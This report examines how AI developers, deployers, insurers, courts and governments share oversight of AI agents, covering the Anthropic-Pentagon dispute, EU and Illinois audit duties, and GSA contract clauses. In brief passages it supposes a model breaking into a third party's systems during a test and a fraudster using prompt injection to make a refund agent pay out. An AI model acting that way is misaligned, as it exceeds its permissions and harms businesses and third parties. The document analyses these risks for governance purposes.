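Safety entries made up less than a fifth of the index but well over half of its empty entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and only three had documented testing by outsiders. A business choosing between agents therefore can't compare their safety from public documents. A company with an empty entry may still have the safeguard and have told its customers about it privately.

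The gaps affect the safeguards in the shop example. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that could act on their own. Twelve agents either offered no monitoring of use or only warned users who had reached their usage limit. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Business platforms generally left that disclosure to the customer, as Anthropic's policy allows, and no one publishes evidence that the customer makes it.

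Knowledge is divided among the companies involved in Breeze, HubSpot's platform for business agents. Breeze uses only OpenAI's models and chooses among them automatically. HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will make of Breeze, and the customers can't inspect the model. The business that sets up an agent decides whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot commissioned a security test but did not publish the method or results.

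Testing the underlying model can't fill this gap, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A good result for the model doesn't show that a refund agent built on it is safe. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card that covered the agent itself, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which control both the model and the software around it.

Nearly all the agents in the index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Only the frontier companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. The three companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini therefore have a great deal of influence, because a stricter usage policy, a better safeguard or a fault at one of them affects many products at once. Nine agents let customers choose between developers, which makes it easier to switch after a failure or to leave a developer whose rules are inconvenient.

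### What EU law makes developers tell deployers

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to anyone, including deployers, who intends to build a model into their own AI system. The documentation must enable them to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties.

An annex sets out the minimum contents, which include

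- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the usage policy and the licence
- the model's architecture, its size and the inputs and outputs it can handle
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- where applicable, the type and origin of the data used for training and testing.

The EU's Code of Practice provides a form on which developers record information about their models. The items listed for deployers are useful to an engineer but include little about safety. Detailed evaluation results for the most powerful models are on a separate list for regulators. Developers may also protect their trade secrets.

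In the shop example, the platform company could demand the documentation under Article 53 because it builds the model into a system. A shop that only uses the finished agent could not, and would have to ask the platform. If the shop wants to know how often prompt injection succeeds, it probably needs to negotiate for that information in its contract.

### Why OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor

Developers can also withdraw a model from a deployer for reasons that have little to do with how the deployer's users behave. Cursor, a popular programming tool, let its users choose among models from several developers. Shah and Kalia reported that in June 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, agreed to buy the firm behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

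On 28 August, after SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It cites earlier breaches by Musk's companies, including one by xAI that Musk had admitted under oath. OpenAI also said that more capable models gave it greater responsibility for how customers used them, and that Cursor would not receive Astra.

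*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, interprets the decision in commercial terms, arguing that access to models had become a competitive weapon and that the withdrawal strengthened OpenAI's own Codex.

Both motives may well have played a part. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, which suggests that it saw no immediate danger in the models Cursor already had. Programmers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts. This fits the safety explanation, because OpenAI would have a direct contract with each programmer, and it fits the commercial one equally well, because OpenAI would still earn the fees. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule in their nearly four years of working together. A deployer can therefore comply with every safety term and still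 lose access to a developer's models when its ownership changes.

### Models that anyone can download

A deployer that fears losing access can choose an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer then loses most of its influence, because it can't see the traffic, suspend an account or take back the copy. The deployer can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. If the developer fixes a flaw in the next version, old copies still in use will continue to have it.

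Some open-weight licences contain no safety rules. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people use the model for almost anything. Meta's licence for its Llama models included a usage policy that banned military use, among other things. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had nevertheless built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off, and a lawsuit against researchers in another country would have had little chance of stopping them.

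A licence still has some force against a large company with a reputation to protect and assets that a court can reach. But the developer must first find out about a breach, and a business that runs the model on its own computers leaves little evidence of one.

Many deployers rent access to open-weight models from a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. The host can monitor requests, check identities and suspend customers, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But the host decides which rules to enforce beyond those in the law and the licence, and a customer who dislikes these extra rules can switch to another host that offers the same model.

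## How customers, insurers and government buyers influence developers

Deployers have the most influence over a developer before they sign its terms, while they can still ask for evidence or buy from someone else. An insurer can strengthen deployers' position by refusing to cover an AI product that nobody has tested. Customers can also push for weaker safeguards. In 2026 the US military demanded that Anthropic drop restrictions on Claude, and when Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from much of its business.

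### What buyers ask for

Large companies usually send a new supplier a security questionnaire. The software company behind the refund agent, for example, might ask a developer where it stores customers' messages, who can read them and whether it trains models on them. A developer could answer these questions well and still sell a model that a fraudster can persuade to issue a refund.

Certificates have a similar limit, because they cover a company's controls and risk management rather than how its model behaves. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Only security is compulsory, and optional subjects include confidentiality and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, comes closer to the model's behaviour because it requires an organisation to assess the risks of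 its AI systems and make someone responsible for them. But it doesn't set a minimum standard for how well a model resists prompt injection, for example.

| What the buyer asks for | Data security | The model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Usually the main subject | Only if the buyer adds its own questions |
| SOC 2 report | Shows whether controls exist and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over several months | Very little |
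| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Some | Shows that the company has a process for AI risks |
| Right to audit | Lets the buyer check records and controls | Only if the contract also covers tests of the model |
| Notice of incidents | Warns the buyer of a breach | Only if "incident" includes harmful behaviour |
| Indemnity (a promise to cover legal claims) | May cover the cost of a breach | Often covers copyright claims over the model's output, but rarely a bad decision |

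A contract's definition of an incident can determine what a developer must tell its customers. If the contract defines an incident as unauthorised access to the customer's data, the developer would not have to tell customers that its model broke into a third party's systems during a test. A buyer concerned about the model's behaviour would need to ask for notice of such cases, and for a warning before the developer replaces the model the buyer has tested.

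### Whether buyers reward safety

Managers can say in a survey that safety matters without giving anything up. A buyer's decision to pay more or accept less capability for a safer model would be much better evidence that buyers value safety, but companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a supplier.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025 on whether they had changed models over the past year. Roughly one in ten had switched to another developer, and two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the same developer. These answers are closer to evidence of real purchases than answers about priorities would be, but they can't show whether safety influenced anyone. They suggest that most customers stay with their current developer, which weakens any threat to leave.

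Court records show that buyers can act within weeks when they can see a risk clearly. After the government announced its sanctions, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them afraid of the consequences of being associated with it. One partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These details come from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The customers were reacting to a legal risk to themselves, so their response is weak evidence of demand for safe models. Few buyers can see a model's safety as clearly, because companies publish so little about their agents.

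Anthropic's refusal does not seem to have ruined it commercially. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC interview, reports that the company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But customers may have just wanted a capable model, and a court order had blocked most of the sanctions for months, so the valuation can't show that customers rewarded the refusal.

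### What insurers can and can't do

Insurance could reward safety without requiring every buyer to understand it. An insurer that charged less to cover a well-tested agent would give the agent's developer a financial reason to test it.

An insurer sets the price of a policy by multiplying the chance of a loss by its likely size and adding a margin. Suppose 1,000 shops use AI agents to handle refunds, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing $50,000 to fraud. The expected loss is $1,000 per shop. If the insurer charges each shop $1,500 a year, it collects $1.5 million and expects to pay out $1 million.

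Insurers would find it hard to know that the chance is 2%, because they learn such figures from years of claims and developers replace their models every few months. Many losses may also occur at the same time. If all the shops use the same model and a new trick works on 200 of them in one week, the insurer owes $10 million. This is a realistic worry because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

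Insurers can protect themselves by excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. An exclusion leaves the risk with the business that bought the policy, which may not notice until it makes a claim. Businesses that notice have a reason to demand more from the developer or buy separate cover.

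Some companies sell separate insurance for the performance of AI systems. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has done so since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI models, began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that covers losses when an AI product performs worse than expected.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a certificate. Its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents covers safety, reliability, data protection and security. To earn the certificate, a company needs an outside audit and technical tests of the agent, which makes AIUC-1 more relevant to how agents behave than SOC 2 is. If an insurer covers only certified agents, and a large customer buys only from insured suppliers, a supplier needs the otherwise voluntary certificate to sell to that customer.

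An insurer that certifies an agent and then pays for its failures has a stronger reason to test it properly than an evaluator who earns a fee whatever happens later. That incentive weakens if one company issues the certificate and another pays the claims. Insurance is also poorly suited to the worst dangers, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has no reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 million or $100 billion.

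### Anthropic's military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for this work. By January 2026 the military version of the policy permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

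Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or enforce these bans technically, so it had less control over the Pentagon than over an ordinary customer whose requests pass through its servers.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include such a term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but kept two.

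Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin noted in her order that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

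Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new draft.

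### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said publicly that the contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that its own safety systems and security-cleared staff would help protect these limits. In a leaked memo to employees, which the court order quotes, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater".

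OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits sound alike, so the main difference was probably who would interpret them. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" will find it hard to object to a use that government lawyers have approved, even if it thinks the model will perform badly. But OpenAI might be able to notice misuse if its staff and safety systems really are involved, whereas Anthropic had a firmer promise but no way to check whether it was kept.

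### Two courts disagree

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. A response could have mattered, because the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on what she called a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts.

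The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access a model after deployment. Changing Claude would require a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends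 "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

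By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate deployed models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. The refusal described in Judge Lin's order involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

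The majority's worry has some basis, because tests before deployment can miss how a new model will behave, but the same worry applies to every developer. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of the same kind, so the only difference was the government's distrust of the company.

The second designation remains in force. The Pentagon can exclude Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad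 importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote that a rehearing was likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the government, which is a small number to generalise from.

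### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that MeriTalk quotes that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The bans also raised a practical concern. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. If so, a commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably find the arrangement unworkable.

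The Pentagon's spokesman also said it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's bans on these two uses would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, though it may still have objected on principle to a supplier writing them.

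Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. It presented the bans as a judgement about what Claude could do reliably, and said it had never objected to a particular military operation. The reliability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic also objected to what the law allows.

According to Freedom Bunker, Michael later told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. His account doesn't match Judge Lin's order, which records only the two bans as still in dispute when the talks failed. Michael may have had another version of the terms in mind.

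The Pentagon was entitled to reject the bans and buy elsewhere, as Hegseth said it could. The sanctions went much further because they threatened Anthropic's other sales. They did not make Anthropic give up the two bans, but before making any threats, the Pentagon had already persuaded it through ordinary bargaining to drop most of its other restrictions. Other developers that want military contracts now know that the Pentagon expects the same permission from them.

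### Federal contract clauses on AI

Civilian agencies have used contracts to ask for more safeguards. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write "unbiased AI principles" into contracts for large language models and to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as the usage policy and a model or system card. Whitford (2026) reports in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* that by May 2026 the administration was using federal contracts to influence frontier developers while expanding voluntary testing before release.

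The most detailed contract terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. Its clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when an agency buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and will handle government data. It generally doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only in its back office. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describe the main duties.

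| Subject | What the clause requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Data | The contractor keeps government data separate from other customers' data, deletes it when the contract ends and does not train models on it without permission |
| Incidents | The contractor reports relevant security incidents within 72 hours, then sends daily updates until it has resolved them |
| Breaches of the clause | The contractor reports material violations within 72 hours of learning of them |
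| Accuracy | The contractor makes "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and admit uncertainty |
| Oversight | Agencies get commercially reasonable means to supervise, intervene in and trace the model's work, including a summary of the steps it records |
| Testing | The government may run automated tests for safety, truthfulness, bias and other qualities |
| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time |
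| Foreign influence | The contractor discloses changes made to the model at a foreign government's request |

The duties on data are much more precise than those on behaviour. An agency can tell whether a report arrived within 72 hours, but could argue for months about whether a developer made reasonable efforts to make its model's answers indicate uncertainty. The right to test the model is therefore the most valuable term for safety, provided that agencies have staff who can run the tests. An agency that finds a serious fault can suspend the model without proving that the contractor broke a rule.

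Vendors can also influence a buyer, as they did with this clause. GSA's first draft, in March, would have banned AI components from outside the United States. GSA dropped the ban in June after heavy criticism from industry, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). More than 75 further comments followed. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft's unbiased AI principles and its possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). GSA then replaced most of the language on bias with the duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) reports that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

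Some of the changes are improvements, since neither side could easily have proved whether a model was free of "ideological judgments". Another change may leave a gap, because the June draft assigned duties to companies according to their role in supplying the AI, while the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A developer whose model runs entirely on another company's computers might therefore have no direct duties under the clause, even though it knows the most about the model's weaknesses.

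The contractor still has to report security incidents and changes to the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor that builds on someone else's model may depend on the developer for this information. It advises contractors to write reporting duties into their agreements with suppliers. Whether a developer accepts those duties depends largely on how much it needs the contractor.

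### Bargaining power

| Buyer | What it can realistically obtain | What it can threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Small deployer | The developer's standard terms, certificates and published documents | To switch models, which the developer may barely notice |
| Cloud partner | Negotiated terms, early information and its own tests | To stop offering the model to its customers |
| Civilian government buyer | Its own clause, after consulting vendors | To suspend the model or buy from a rival |
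| Pentagon | Looser restrictions as well as extra security | To exclude the developer from defence work, including work for other contractors |

A small company usually has to accept a developer's terms. A company that spends $20,000 a year on Claude is unlikely to get the results of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, even if its request is reasonable. Its only leverage is the ability to switch to another developer's model, if its software makes that easy.

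Cloud providers have much more influence over developers than individual customers do, because they bring developers many customers at once and often run the models on their own machines. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also both test each new Claude model before it is used on military systems. A cloud provider could refuse to release a model until it passes those tests, but it would lose sales if the model was popular.

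The Pentagon's power over Anthropic came mainly from its influence over other buyers. The Pentagon's own agreement with the company was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the full sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because contractors and other agencies would leave too.

Small buyers could gain some of this strength by asking for the same thing. If thousands of them required AIUC-1, or copied GSA's 72-hour rule into their own contracts, a developer could no longer dismiss the request as peculiar to one customer. A small software company that sells to a federal agency can already tell the developer that it can't make the sale without notice of changes to the model, though the developer may still decide that the company's business isn't worth the trouble.

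## How company practice becomes a standard and then a legal duty

Small buyers can all demand the same safeguard only if someone has written wording they can copy. Courts and legislators can then use that wording too. The duty to let outsiders assess a developer's safety has appeared in company policies, an industry report, a European code and an American state law, with different wording in each.

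### From "where appropriate" to "shall"

The legal duty began as a promise that companies could withdraw, as OpenAI did when it made outside testers' access discretionary. In the commitments they signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments still lets developers decide whether to have one, since it covers them "where appropriate". The report describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's own work, for example by repeating a test on which the model scored just below a dangerous threshold, examine the developer's safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The report advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and allows sufficiently independent employees of the developer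 to do some of the open-ended testing. It is looser than OpenAI's original promise, because a company could follow it without ever using an outside assessor.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much stricter. Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This applies to each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models, such as loss of control. There are two exemptions:

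- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed or that was on the market before the Code. Among other conditions, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

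A developer that uses no outside evaluator has to justify this to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. A developer could exploit the second exemption by offering terms so poor that no qualified evaluator applies.

The Code continues to apply after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed both protections in 2024. Signatories normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. That limit covers models on the market, so it would not lift the ban on Transluce publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models.

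The Code came out in July 2025, a month before the Forum's report. Five of the six Forum members with safety frameworks signed it, and Meta declined. Yet the Forum described the contents of its report as practices "rather than prescribed standards", and added that such standards did not yet exist. The looser industry text and the stricter European one were therefore available at the same time, rather than the first developing into the second, and a developer could cite whichever suited it.

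Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" from 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A developer is large under the law if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million and it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York have similar laws, but only Illinois requires an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

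### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois duty is more binding than the European one but narrower. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which mainly requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. The auditor does not have to test a model. The framework must describe how the company approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", but the law doesn't require the company to use them. A company whose framework promises outside testing "where appropriate" could pass every audit without commissioning any outside tests. It would have to disclose this, because its report on each model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

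Suppose a company's framework promises an outside evaluator 20 business days with every major model, but the company allows only four. The auditor should report this as a material deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. Illinois' attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the audit rule covers, so the publicity would probably hurt more. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act, or up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

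Illinois also settles several points that METR and Transluce had to negotiate with developers:

- The auditor sees all the materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises.
- The company may redact the report for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those reasons allow.
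- The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in a developer would surely count. It is less clear whether earning money from installing Claude would give a consultancy such as Accenture a financial interest in Anthropic.

The law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor among these recipients. An engineer might therefore be safer reporting a neglected safeguard to the attorney general than to the auditor.

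### How a standard works before anyone enforces it

Standards make bargaining easier because the parties can refer to a text instead of arguing over every term. An evaluator who wants a fair chance to find problems needs enough time, computing power, background information and access to the model. Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers all of these, so the evaluator can ask a signatory for "Appendix 3.4 terms" and leave the signatory to explain any refusal. Transluce plans to document its pilot under AEF-1, which likewise saves it from writing its own list of what readers should know.

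Outsiders can also use a standard to grade companies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers with the Code's Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, nine months before the Commission could enforce them. Companies can copy a standard into their own policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code. It also draws on California's SB 53 and METR's comparison of existing company policies. A developer that adapts the template will take on much of the Code's wording, even if it does no business in Europe.

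Contracts can make a voluntary standard binding. A bank could require a developer to follow Appendix 3.5 as a condition of sale, just as a buyer can require AIUC-1 certification. If the developer did not comply, the bank could sue. Legislators also borrow from standards. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly proposed letting a developer satisfy one of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements.

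Courts may treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the leading American case on industry custom, barges were lost in a 1928 storm while being towed by tugs that had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug operators did not provide radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable in 1932 because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a victim's lawyers could cite the Code against a developer that skipped outside testing, and the developer could not be sure that following the Forum's looser report would protect it. Courts have yet to settle how this reasoning applies to AI evaluations. Illinois does not let private parties sue under SB 315, but the law preserves duties that exist under other laws, so an ordinary negligence claim would remain possible.

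A developer's own promises can also become enforceable. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025) and has applied since January 2026. Like the New York and Illinois laws, it requires large developers to "implement, comply with, and publish" their frameworks, in DLA Piper's (2026) summary. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so breaking a promise about outside testing, which once brought only embarrassment, can now lead to a financial penalty.

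But a company can avoid the penalty by promising less. If its framework leaves outside testing to its own discretion, an attorney general cannot easily prove a breach. OpenAI gave itself that discretion months before SB 53 became law, so the law did not cause the change, but OpenAI now has a legal reason not to reverse it. Both the Code and SB 315 make such changes more visible. A signatory to the Code must record how and why it changed its framework, and a large developer in Illinois must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. These rules address the unannounced revisions that Zhu found, but companies will still write the explanations themselves.

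### The AI Assurance Levels

A law can require an audit without making clear how much confidence the audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate that confidence. The levels differ in how much the auditor must take on trust and how much of the company the audit covers.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Status in January 2026 |
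|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's word | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
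| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | As for AAL-3 | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI", so a typical assessment at the time probably fell short of even the first level. METR's agreement with Anthropic, made nine months later in October, looks closer to AAL-2 because it covers the company's safety practices as well as its models. Transluce's narrower pilot at OpenAI looks more like AAL-1.

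An Illinois audit would be hard to place on the AAL scale. It resembles AAL-2 in that the auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. But the auditor measures the company mostly against its own framework, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply regulations and industry best practice too. They also want a conclusion to lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop holding. Developers release models every few months, so some of an annual audit's conclusions could be out of date for most of the year.

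The scale is more useful for describing audits than for certifying them. A buyer who learns that an audit reached AAL-1 knows the auditor relied heavily on what the company provided, which the word "audited" alone doesn't convey. But two auditors could disagree about whether a company had shared enough for AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that supervises American financial auditors, and it could settle these disagreements.

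### Who writes the standards

Illinois law requires a company's framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Very few standards for auditing frontier AI exist yet, so whoever writes the first widely accepted ones will decide much of what the law requires in practice.

Developers have knowledge that a good standard needs. The Forum notes that a model's score can depend on small changes to the prompt or on technical settings, and that a test of general biology may be a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon. People who run these tests every week know such problems better than legislators do. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that requiring fixed credentials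 such as a PhD would exclude capable evaluators. The final Code accepts equivalent research or engineering experience, which is sensible in such a young field.

The danger is that developers will write duties they already meet. The Forum says its report mainly describes approaches that its members use or have considered, and such a text can hardly require more of them than they already do. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned that large American companies had influenced the Code and that it might merely legitimise existing practices. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code but offered developers dedicated workshops.

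The drafting history only partly supports this worry. Outside assessment was probably the most contentious measure, according to Soder and Oueslati, who argued for it in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025). In March 2025, DOT Europe, which lobbies for internet companies, complained to Euronews (2025) that mandatory outside assessment went beyond the AI Act. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) objected instead that the third draft let companies avoid it by citing their own expertise.

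The unsigned industry paper proposed keeping outside assessment optional and encouraging it only if the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them and qualified outsiders were available. The final Code requires signatories to get an outside evaluation when, roughly, the model poses additional risks and qualified outsiders are available, regardless of the company's own expertise. This is close to the requirement Soder and Oueslati had asked for, which included an exemption after a four-week search. The industry paper also proposed removing harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but the final Code kept it.

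The Code also called for more testing time than some developers were giving. Developers lost the main argument over Appendix 3.5, but words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" still leave them a good deal of discretion. These words mean little unless the AI Office has staff who can judge what is adequate. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

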